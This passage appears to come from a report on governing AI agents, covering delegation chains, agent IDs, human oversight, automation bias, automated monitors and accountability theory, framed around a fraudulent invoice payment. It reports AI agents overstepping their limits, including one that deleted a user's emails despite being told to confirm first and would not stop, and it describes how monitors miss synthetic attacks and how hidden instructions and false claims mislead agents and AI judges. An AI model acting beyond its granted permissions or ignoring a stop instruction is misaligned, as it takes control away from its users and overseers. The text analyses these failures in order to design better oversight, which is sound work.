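4. When the invoice agent calls the sub-agent, it passes on a new and narrower token instead of a copy of its own. This one might allow a check of a single account number within the next five minutes.

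A delegation chain is the sequence of grants from the principal to the action. Permissions should shrink or stay the same at each hand-over, so the sub-agent's permissions should be a subset of the invoice agent's. The same limit applies to the first grant. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not give an agent more access than they have themselves. An investigator who has all the tokens can follow them back from the payment to the finance department.

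Narrow permissions limit what each agent can do directly, but not what others do based on its answers. The sub-agent in the invoice case had no access to the retailer's money, but an agent that did have access relied on its reply and sent 9,400 euros to a fraudster. The record therefore has to show who relied on which information as well as who granted which permission.

### Where delegation chains break

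According to IMDA, identity systems designed around one individual also work poorly when an agent serves several people with different permissions. For example, a purchasing clerk and a finance manager might both use the invoice agent, but only the manager may see bank details. If the agent uses bank details remembered from the manager's task while working for the clerk, the log may show the agent as properly authorised even though the clerk had no right to see them.

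Another problem arises when sub-agents create further sub-agents. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) describe each hand-over as a potential gap in accountability and a chance for an agent to gain permissions it should not have. They say companies rarely verify these chains cryptographically or assign responsibility for them explicitly. They also warn that individually authorised steps can combine into something nobody authorised. The invoice agent was allowed to edit a supplier's record and to pay a supplier, but presumably nobody at the retailer meant to let it redirect a payment based on an email.

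Tracing an action is harder still when it crosses from one company to another. The retailer's log contains its question to the checking service and the reply, but any record of why the reply was wrong would be in the vendor's log. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google published in 2025, lets agents from different companies find one another and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes a card listing its abilities and how to log in to it. Kurtz and Krawiecka find that these hand-overs still lack a verifiable record of who is accountable.

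As a partial remedy, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies publish signed references to their private records. The vendor could attach to its reply a record number, its model version and a digest of the full record. An auditor who later obtained the record could confirm that the vendor had not altered it, and the vendor would not have to disclose its internal workings to every customer. This works only if the vendor keeps the record and someone has the right to demand it.

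Tracing can also fail in a system that looks open. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from posts shown to users of the social network X and followed the company's published recommendation code backwards to find what had selected them. They found 13 dead ends, where code in use relied on models, services, lists or settings missing from the release. An investigator following a payment into a vendor's sub-agent would face much the same obstacle, although X's recommendation system is not itself an agent.

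Standards for agent identity are at an early stage. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that in 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence started a project on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents, which they take as a sign that American standards are coming. IMDA notes that companies are extending their staff identity systems to agents, and that a common protocol for connecting agents with tools now includes OAuth 2.1, an established standard for granting software limited access.

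### IDs for agents

Tokens show what an agent may do, but a company dealing with an unfamiliar agent may want to know more about it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes IDs that would work like aircraft tail numbers, which can be used to look up each aircraft's maintenance and incident history. An ID would combine a unique identifier with information such as the agent's test results, past incidents and deployer. It would belong to an instance, meaning one user's particular session with a system, because the same system can behave quite differently in different sessions. If an instance created others, its ID could be linked to theirs, so that an investigator who caught one of a thousand scam agents could find the one that started them.

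An ID is useful only if others can rely on it. The 2024 paper identifies three attacks: changing an ID on its way to the recipient, forging one in someone else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can deal with much of this, but the recipient must still trust whoever issued the ID. A genuine ID also doesn't make an answer correct; the checking service's sub-agent could have had one and still been wrong.

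Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, add identity binding: verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to licence plates, which connect cars to drivers. The link can give investigators a starting point even if that person or company is not fully to blame. However, IDs need wide adoption to work, because an ID doesn't help a website or bank that doesn't recognise it. The 2024 paper recommends only limited experiments at first, especially where agents handle money or contact people. For example, payment services might slow down agents without IDs but should not block them.

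### The privacy objection

Extensive logging creates a large store of sensitive information. The invoice log would contain names, bank details, private correspondence and how long each finance employee took over every approval. A thief would want the bank details, and a manager might use the approval times to pressure staff. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging as little personal content as possible, preferring metadata to message text, and recording who reads the log. They also warn that having logs should not legitimise the surveillance of workers or users.

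The retailer could put only a digest of each message in the permanent log and keep the message itself in a separate store with tighter access. It could then delete the message when it no longer needed it, and the hash chain would remain valid. However, an investigator who arrived after the deletion could confirm that there was a message but couldn't read it. Digests of short items also give little secrecy, since anyone can compute digests of possible account numbers until one matches. The software should therefore add a secret random value to each item before computing its digest.

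Another reply is that some kinds of tracing protect privacy. Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner (2025), in *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment*, argue that people who share their data with a bank or health service want to know who has it and what they are doing with it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and, in many cases, to delete it on request. A company can't reliably do either without knowing where the data went. Liao and colleagues cite an estimate in a leaked Facebook memo that comprehensively tracking the company's internal use of personal data would take five years and hundreds of person-years of work.

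One proposed protocol would let consumers follow their data from one company to the next. It is work in progress and was not designed for agents. It addresses only part of the objection, because a record of where someone's data went is much less intrusive than a record of everything an employee typed. An agent's log could easily contain both, and the reasons for recording where data went don't justify keeping what employees typed.

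An agent can be linked to a person without publishing the person's name. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only to authorised parties, such as a court, or that the agent could prove that a real person is responsible for it without revealing who. This would let the supplier's lawyers find the right company without letting every website build a profile of an agent's user. But somebody has to run the intermediary and decide who is authorised, and the 2024 paper on IDs notes that it is difficult to stop recipients from passing a name on.

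## Control: limiting, directing and stopping an agent

Control is the power to limit, direct, stop or reverse what an agent does. A perfect record of the invoice agent's work would show the retailer how it lost 9,400 euros, but preventing the loss would have required control. Monitoring, notification, legal authority and technical ability can each be mistaken for control. A finance employee who can watch the payments on a screen but cannot pause them has no control over them, and neither does a supplier that is notified of a change to its bank details but cannot block it. The finance director has the legal authority to halt any payment from the company's account, but cannot exercise it at ten in the evening without a working way to halt the agent. An engineer at the system provider may be able to switch the agent off but have no right to do so.

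### Means of control in order of time

The deployer begins controlling an agent before it runs, by choosing its tools and permissions. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the minimum it needs for its task. An agent without permission to edit bank details cannot redirect a supplier's payments, even if a fraudulent email deceives it. The retailer could leave those edits to an employee, though genuine changes would then take somewhat longer.

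While the agent is working, ordinary software outside the model can check each tool call before it takes effect. One of IMDA's case studies is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that specifies which employee records the agent can use, which expense claims qualify, and the maximum total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow.

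The retailer could instead write "never pay more than 10,000 euros" in the agent's instructions. The model would usually comply, but nothing forces it to, because its next step depends on everything in its input, including emails from strangers. A limit in the payment software is stronger because the model can only request a payment. If it requests 12,000 euros, the software compares the amount with the limit and refuses, whatever justification the request includes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

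External limits have weaknesses too, because somebody has to foresee what to forbid, and a rule can permit more than it seems to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that many users of the company's coding agent have rules that let it run any Python program without asking, which is nearly the same as allowing every command. In the invoice case, the 10,000-euro limit worked as designed but didn't stop the fraudulent payment, which was below it.

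Human approval comes immediately before an action. IMDA advises organisations to keep each approval request short and make the risk clear, and suggests requiring a written justification for high-risk decisions. It also recommends refusing an action by default when nobody is available to approve it, which prevents an approver's absence from leaving a gap in control.

During the task, a person can interrupt the agent to correct it or take over, or shut it down to end its work. Both methods are more dependable when they work outside the model, for example by cancelling the agent's access to the payment system, than when they rely on a message asking it to stop. Timing also matters because a shutdown does not undo earlier changes. If an employee had shut down the invoice agent after it changed the supplier's record but before it paid, that payment would not have gone out, but the fraudster's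 account number would have stayed in the record for the next one.

Once an agent has acted, the only control left is to reverse the action. The retailer can restore the old bank details in seconds if its software keeps earlier versions. Recovering the money depends on the banks and on whether the fraudster has already moved it. A deployer can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. A one-day hold on the first payment to any changed account would have given the retailer time to cancel the payment.

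### Forms of human oversight

Human oversight, in which people watch an agent and can intervene, is one way of exercising control. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Oversight takes three main forms.

| Form | What happens | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The agent waits until a person agrees | Whether the action happens at all |
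| Supervision with power to intervene | The agent carries on while a person watches | Whatever the agent has not yet done |
| Review afterwards | A person examines completed actions | Reversible effects, and the agent's future limits |

Approval and supervision differ most when the person does nothing. An agent that needs approval then makes no payments, while an agent that is only supervised makes all of them. Approval is therefore safer in principle, but it takes a lot of time.

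Suppose the invoice agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one. Reviewing all of them would take 16.7 hours, slightly more than two people can do in an eight-hour day. Reviewing only the riskiest 5%, or 100 actions, would take 50 minutes, but this relies on the retailer correctly identifying which actions are riskiest.

| How the retailer selects actions for review | Does a reviewer see the fraudulent payment? |
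|---|---|
| At random | One chance in twenty |
| The largest payments | Only if few payments that day are larger |
| Actions the agent reports being unsure about | Probably not, because the sub-agent confirmed the account |
| First payments to a changed account | Yes |

Even when a system selects the right cases for review, reviewers still have to stop the bad ones. If it refers 80% of bad payments to reviewers and they stop 60% of those, they stop 48% of all bad payments. Referring more cases may raise the share of bad payments that reviewers see but lower the share of those that they stop. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine request, the reviewer is tired and ready to keep clicking "approve".

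Companies that sell agents recognise the limits of human review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft, responding to a US government consultation, argued for referring only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without scrutiny after seeing too many, as a core weakness. Dayos, an automation company, considers whether human review is realistic when it decides how much autonomy to give its agent.

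### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has worked well before. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the system did not flag. The invoice agent's reviewers could make both kinds, since the sub-agent's reply was wrong advice and the agent did not flag a problem.

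Researchers studied over-reliance on automation long before language models. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), covered aviation, medicine and military work and attributed over-reliance to how people allocate their attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the bias persists with newer AI tools, but that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

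*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found evidence of automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. An accountant who will have to explain a missing payment may therefore be more careful than a typical study participant.

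In Yan's study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action still approved 40% of these seven. One of them, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, looked harmless, and 88% approved it. Without the call, the rate is still about 32%.

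Another group in Yan's study could set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When later asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all the designs. However, the scenario involved no real money or accounts, so they risked little by approving actions.

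In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's program contained a silent defect, a fault that the standard checks did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people checked the agent's work beyond the compulsory test, but often in the wrong way. One program that was supposed to calculate a customer's balance ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Similarly, an employee checking a payment may carefully confirm the amount and invoice number without thinking to check the account.

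A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the latter figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the evidence that alertness fades as suggestive. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results.

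### What users of a real agent do

Anthropic has published the largest figures on how often people approve an agent's actions. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high rate alone does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

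The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care than a developer whose files are at risk. This explains the decline during a session less well, because they had no more at stake at the beginning. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting a task. Some of those rejections must concern taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people examine a plan more closely than one more line of code.

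Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rises to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to supervising them, but acknowledges that it could also mean experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

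Among tool calls through Anthropic's public API, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound, since the model that classified the calls sometimes detected a person who was not there. At the 0.8% rate, an agent taking 2,000 actions a day would take 16 irreversible ones. Most of an invoice agent's payments would presumably be irreversible.

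Anthropic concludes that lawmakers should not require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the independent studies also give little reason to rely on approval alone. The case for supervision is weaker outside programming. A user can often check code by running it, but a finance employee cannot test a bank transfer before it is sent.

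*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make the effect clear. A prompt to run a setup script may look routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's case studies, explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language.

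Deployers can also test their reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them. The retailer, for example, might insert a fake change of bank details every week. The paper also suggests moving reviewers between tasks and choosing reviewers who have the right expertise and do not benefit from approving the work. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it.

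### Automated monitoring

Software does not get tired, so a deployer might prefer to have a program check the agent's actions. Claude Code's "auto mode" does this with a second model that blocks actions it classifies as too risky. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic found that this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its rate did not fall during a session. The testers caught six commands that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total only slightly, to 943, or 89.6%.

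Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the work they were doing.

Critics object that a monitor still depends on people to decide what it should block, discover what it misses and respond to its alarms. Yan's study shows how the response to alarms can fail. In one group, a model screened the assistant's actions and referred all seven unrequested ones to the user, but users approved 46% of them.

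False claims can also mislead a monitor. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict, even when the judge can inspect the evidence. A monitor at the retailer could easily fail this way, because it would find the sub-agent's false confirmation just before the payment. Suppressing the influence of earlier claims, for example by telling the judge to ignore them, can also remove helpful corrections.

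Deliberate attacks are an even harder problem. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, the check missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Simon Willison, who blogs about AI tools, worries most about malicious instructions hidden in the content an agent reads. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models. Willison "would love to believe" that this means the problem is solved, but he seems unconvinced.

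The objection is correct that people still have work to do after the move, but that work may be easier. A deployer can run a monitor on thousands of known frauds overnight and count the misses, a test that would exhaust an employee. It can also let the monitor block clear cases and have people review only the few decisions that need several minutes each. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

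### Meaningful human control

A person can have a working stop button and still have little influence over what matters. Debates about autonomous weapons made this problem prominent. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and notes that it still has no universally accepted definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes a philosophical definition intended for civilian systems as well as weapons.

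Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being "in the loop" is not enough for human control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but may lack the information or options to make a real decision. Their account adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. The account turns these requirements into two conditions for an autonomous system, called tracking and tracing.

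The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Whether a system meets this condition depends on what it would do if those reasons or facts were different. For example, a program learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies, but it did well only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

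The invoice agent has a similar fault. The retailer wants to pay the supplier, so the relevant fact is whether the account belongs to the supplier. The agent relied instead on a checking service's answer to that question. The answer is correct on most days, so nobody noticed the fault. When the answer was wrong, the agent still acted on it.

The relevant reasons need not be the operator's own. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws even if its passenger is in a hurry. The reasons also need not be good. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the attack may be under meaningful human control and still be a crime. Designers can also make tracking easier by changing the system's surroundings, for example by giving autonomous cars separate lanes. The retailer could accept new bank details only through a secure supplier portal, so its agent never has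 to judge an email.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The tracing condition depends on whether someone understands the agent and accepts responsibility for it, and has little to do with keeping records. Suppose the retailer has a flawless log of every payment, but nobody there or at the system provider realises that the agent will accept whatever the checking service replies. The condition fails even though the payments are traceable. It would hold for a shopkeeper who builds a small agent to pay three suppliers, knows where it is likely to go wrong and accepts responsibility for it, but keeps no logs from which an investigator could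 reconstruct a payment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want somebody to be able and motivated to prevent harm, not just someone to blame afterwards.

There may be nobody who meets the condition. In their military example, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Likewise, the system provider's engineers might know that the invoice agent never contacts the supplier's bank, while the retailer's finance director takes responsibility for payments because she believes it does. Naming the director in a policy document would not solve this problem. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) explains that the responsible person needs suitable training and a practical way to act.

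### Objections to meaningful human control

Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, would require a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Tracking and tracing are too weak by that standard, because a system could satisfy both with nobody present when it acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that people can control an outcome from a distance through planning and design. But they agree with the critics that the robotic weapons of 2018 could not be trusted to start attacks unsupervised in unpredictable surroundings. Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology also argues that military systems can be permissible even if they choose and attack targets without human input at the time.

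Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes a scenario in which a drone asks permission to strike a vehicle that will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires and kills six civilians. If we ask only whether the operator had meaningful control, we overlook whoever allowed the drone to treat silence as permission. The retailer made a milder version of that choice when it let payments below 10,000 euros go out without approval.

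Kozlovski raises a different difficulty, that the relevant reasons may not favour a single action. Suppose a supplier offers a discount for early payment while the retailer is short of cash. The retailer has good reasons both to pay now and to wait, and neither set may clearly outweigh the other. Tracking requires the agent to respond to the balance of reasons, but here the balance does not settle what it should do. The retailer could write a rule for such cases or have the agent refer them to a person. Referral leaves the choice to a person, but it adds to the reviewers' workload and depends on the agent recognising that the reasons do not settle the matter.

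The tracing condition is also vague about how much a person must understand. Kozlovski notes that it could require knowing how a system typically behaves or expert knowledge of its inner logic, and that the framework leaves this open to fit different settings. That flexibility makes the condition hard to audit. If it required a full understanding of the model, probably nobody could meet it for any agent built on a large language model. For the invoice agent, a more realistic standard would require the person to know which facts the agent checks and which it accepts from another system without checking.

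## Accountability: who answers, to whom, with what consequences

Once the invoice agent has paid the fraudster, the retailer has little left to control. The supplier wants the retailer to explain what happened and pay what it owes. These are demands for accountability, which deals mainly with past conduct.

Much of the research on AI accountability borrows its definition from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor, or account-giver, can be a person or an organisation. The forum is whoever is owed the account, such as a court, a manager or a customer.

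In the invoice case, the retailer is an account-giver and the supplier is one of its forums. The supplier can ask why the money never arrived, reject the answer, and stop deliveries or sue. If the retailer only published a general statement about payment fraud, it would be somewhat transparent but not accountable, because no particular forum could question it. It would also not be accountable if it were free to ignore the supplier's questions.

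Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it an account is just information that someone chose to provide. The forum does not have to impose consequences. Bovens avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen. In many countries they cannot punish anyone, but they are good at getting complaints put right. Consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and a forum may also reward good conduct.

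People can change how they act because they expect to have to answer for it. A finance director who expects the auditors to ask about changed bank details may start confirming them by telephone before any fraud occurs.

### From explanation to remedy

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reviews how several fields use the term "accountability" and adopts three phases from the public administration scholar Schillemans. In the information phase, the account-giver reports on its conduct. In the debate phase, the forum questions the report and the account-giver defends it. In the judgment phase, the forum reaches a conclusion and decides what should follow.

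Suppose the retailer first tells the supplier, truthfully but misleadingly, that it paid on time to the account in its records. The supplier asks when those records changed and who checked the new account, and the retailer produces the sub-agent's reply. The supplier then asks why nobody telephoned. Only this debate reveals that the retailer changed the account because of an email. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, observes that discussions of accountable AI often omit the debate phase and concentrate on the request for information and the response.

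Punishment is only one possible outcome. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies, drawn from work by Gibbons on public services:

| Remedy | Example from the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Redress | The retailer pays the supplier the 9,400 euros it owes |
| Compensation | The retailer covers the interest on a loan the supplier needed while it waited |
| Sanction | The supplier stops letting the retailer buy on credit |
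| Guarantee against repetition | The retailer confirms every change of bank details by telephone |

A forum may order a remedy even if the account-giver did nothing wrong. In Cranefield and Oren's example, a tribunal may clear a contractor who followed every safety rule before an accident and still recommend additional safety procedures. Kun's model of AI accountability ends with updates to the AI, because the purpose of judging past conduct is to improve future conduct.

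Scholars disagree about what a forum may punish. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) compares Bovens's definition with one by the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, which includes only sanctions for failing to inform or explain. Under Lindberg's definition, penalising the checking service for refusing to explain its false reply to the retailer would count as accountability, but penalising it for the reply itself would not. Bovens's definition covers both penalties. The difference affects what a company must record, since proving that a vendor refused to answer takes much less evidence than proving that its answer was careless.

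### Responsibility, blame, answerability and liability

Accountability overlaps with several other terms that people often use in its place.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for a task | A duty to get something done | The finance department has to make sure that suppliers receive their money |
| Causal responsibility | Having helped to bring an outcome about | The sub-agent's false reply contributed to the wrong payment |
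| Blame | Fault for an outcome, given what someone knew and could have done | A manager ignored a warning that the checking service was unreliable |
| Answerability | A duty to respond when someone asks for an explanation | The finance director has to tell the board how the fraud happened |
| Liability | A legal duty to bear the consequences of harm, usually by paying compensation | A court orders the retailer to cover the supplier's losses |

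Responsibility, blame, liability and accountability do not always go together. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example from the public administration scholar Melvin Dubnick, in which you leave the seat between two strangers on a bus empty, and they meet and eventually marry. You are partly responsible for the marriage, but nobody will call you to account for it. A company can also be liable without deserving blame, or answerable for something its predecessors did. Answerability is only part of accountability, because someone may have to answer questions without facing any consequences, which Jonathan Fox calls a soft form of accountability.

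Cranefield and Oren cite two philosophers who each list nine senses of "responsibility", and the two lists differ. A contract or policy that makes someone "responsible" for an agent therefore needs to specify whether that person must run the agent, explain it or pay for its mistakes.

### Many hands and many forums

An account-giver often answers to several forums. A court would ask whether the retailer still owes the supplier money, while an auditor would ask whether the retailer's payment checks were adequate. If the finance director is a qualified accountant, a professional body might ask whether she met its standards. Each forum applies its own criteria and may reach a different judgment on the same facts, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

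A forum can also have trouble finding the right account-giver, because many people contributed to the outcome. This is the problem of many hands, and Bovens describes four ways to deal with it:

- **Corporate:** The supplier holds the retailer to account as a company, without having to find out who configured the agent.
- **Hierarchical:** The finance director answers to outsiders for the whole department, then calls her own staff to account.
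- **Collective:** The forum may pick any member of the department to answer for all of it.
- **Individual:** Each person answers for what they contributed.

Bovens considers individual accountability the fairest way to assign punishment, but it requires detailed knowledge of who did what. Collective accountability avoids that work but treats a junior clerk the same as the manager who set the payment threshold, so it suits only special cases such as small committees. The supplier will probably prefer to deal with the company, but the retailer can still investigate individuals afterwards.

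Managers can divide such work within an organisation using a RACI chart, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. Several people may be responsible, meaning that they do the work, but only one is accountable for it. If two people were accountable, each could assume that the other had checked the agent. At the retailer, an engineer might connect the agent to the payment system and a clerk might write its instructions, but the finance director answers for the result.

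The accountable person also needs authority over the activity. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "nominal responsibility" for cases where someone is formally responsible but has no power to intervene. The clerk would have nominal responsibility if a chart named the clerk as accountable but only the director could suspend the agent. An internal chart also gives outsiders no right to an answer, so the supplier still needs a claim against the company itself.

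### Koppell's broader view

"Accountability" is popular partly because it is vague. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) cites Dubnick's survey of bills proposed in the US Congress between 2001 and 2006. In each two-year term, 50 to 70 bills had the word in their titles, but most rarely used it anywhere else, let alone defined it.

In *Pathologies of Accountability*, Koppell (2005) distinguishes five meanings of the word and treats them all as dimensions of accountability. The meanings below follow Cranefield and Oren's summary.

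| Dimension | Meaning | Question about the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The organisation explains or accounts for its actions | Has it explained the wrong payment? |
| Liability | It faces consequences for its performance | Does it lose anything by paying the wrong account? |
| Controllability | Another party can induce its behaviour | Can its owners make it change how it uses the agent? |
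| Responsibility | It follows laws and norms of behaviour | Did it follow accepted practice for changing bank details? |
| Responsiveness | It attends to the demands and needs of those it serves | Does it deal with suppliers' complaints? |

Koppell argues that organisations perform badly when people expect different kinds of accountability from them at once, which he calls "multiple accountabilities disorder". His example is ICANN, the organisation that administers the internet's address directory, whose leaders struggled with conflicting expectations in its first four years. PA Times' *Seeking Accountability in a M.A.D. World* notes that the speed needed to be responsive can conflict with the thoroughness needed to be transparent. The supplier wants its money today, but the auditor may want the retailer to establish exactly what happened before it pays anyone again.

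Koppell treats transparency and control as parts of accountability, while Bovens keeps them separate from it. Transparency can give a forum the information it needs, but it doesn't require anyone to scrutinise that information. Accountability is one way of controlling conduct, but some others, such as direct orders, involve no explanation or justification. A spending limit controls the invoice agent even if nobody has to answer for its payments. Some of the disagreement is only about words, since Koppell's "transparency" includes explaining one's actions, which is closer to answerability.

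Bovens describes the broad view as treating accountability as a virtue and the narrow view as treating it as a mechanism. Conduct that satisfies the narrow view can still fall short on the broad one. For example, a retailer that always pays late, explains itself fully each time and accepts the penalty would meet Bovens's narrow definition but do badly on Koppell's dimensions of responsibility and responsiveness.

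Accountability is hard to measure because standards of good conduct vary between roles and institutions, and no common scale exists for combining, say, transparency and responsiveness. Researchers can still make progress by spelling out their standards. The Global Accountability Report, for example, assessed 30 international organisations a year on transparency, participation, evaluation and complaint handling.

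The narrow view makes it easier to find out whether accountability exists, because an investigator can check for an account-giver, a forum, a duty to explain and possible consequences. But finding all four does not show that they improve anything. Bovens mentions an "accountability trap", in which officials get better at satisfying their forums without getting better at their jobs. A finance team could keep perfect approval records, for example, and still approve fraudulent payments.

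The narrow definition is better for comparing the four terms. If transparency and control are parts of accountability by definition, it makes no sense to ask whether a company could be accountable without them. Koppell's list is still useful for finding out what people want when they demand "accountability".

### Whether an agent can be accountable

Cranefield and Oren argue that software agents, as well as people and organisations, could give accounts and demand them from others. An agent would have to decide which records to keep, choose what to include in its account, and answer follow-up questions. It would also use the outcome to improve how it works.

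They illustrate this with an invented earthquake-relief operation, in which a human operator supervises robots and drones from several countries. A supply robot is blocking a rescue robot on a narrow route, so the supply robot takes a detour that should delay its delivery by an hour. It then meets an obstacle that is not on its map, and clearing it takes several more hours. The condition of the wounded people waiting for the supplies gets much worse.

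The operator asks the supply robot why it did not take the direct route, and confirms with the rescue robot that it was on an urgent mission. The operator then asks why the supply robot did not request a new aerial map. It replies that its rules allow this only when the mission is high-priority and the map is at least a day old. Its mission was high-priority, but its map was only two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour, sends a large drone with the supplies, and orders more frequent mapping, which means postponing the mapping drones' maintenance.

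Several days later, some of those drones stop working. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator postponed the maintenance without consulting a technician. A new rule requires operators to consult a technician before postponing maintenance.

Nobody in this story is punished. The emergency delivery is redress, and the new rules are meant to prevent a repeat. This fits Cranefield and Oren's emphasis on correction and learning. The broken drones show that a remedy can cause new harm. The scenario is fictional, though, and there is little research on how accountability works for real agents. Rystrøm and colleagues found no studies of agents among the public administration papers they reviewed, and they warn that findings about chatbots do not carry over to agents.

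Giving an account is also easier in this scenario than it would be for an agent built on a language model, because the supply robot can name the exact rule that determined its choice. The invoice agent's explanation might be just as clear but, like the written reasoning in the hint tests, fail to reflect what determined its choice, so the forum would also need independent logs. Cranefield and Oren leave open how much of the record an account should include.

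A more basic objection is that an agent has nothing to lose. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 27 interviews with AI professionals and argue that AI systems lack capacities that accountability requires, such as understanding a punishment or learning from it. One engineering manager said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". A computer science professor compared AI to a dog, saying that if it bites you, you sue the owner.

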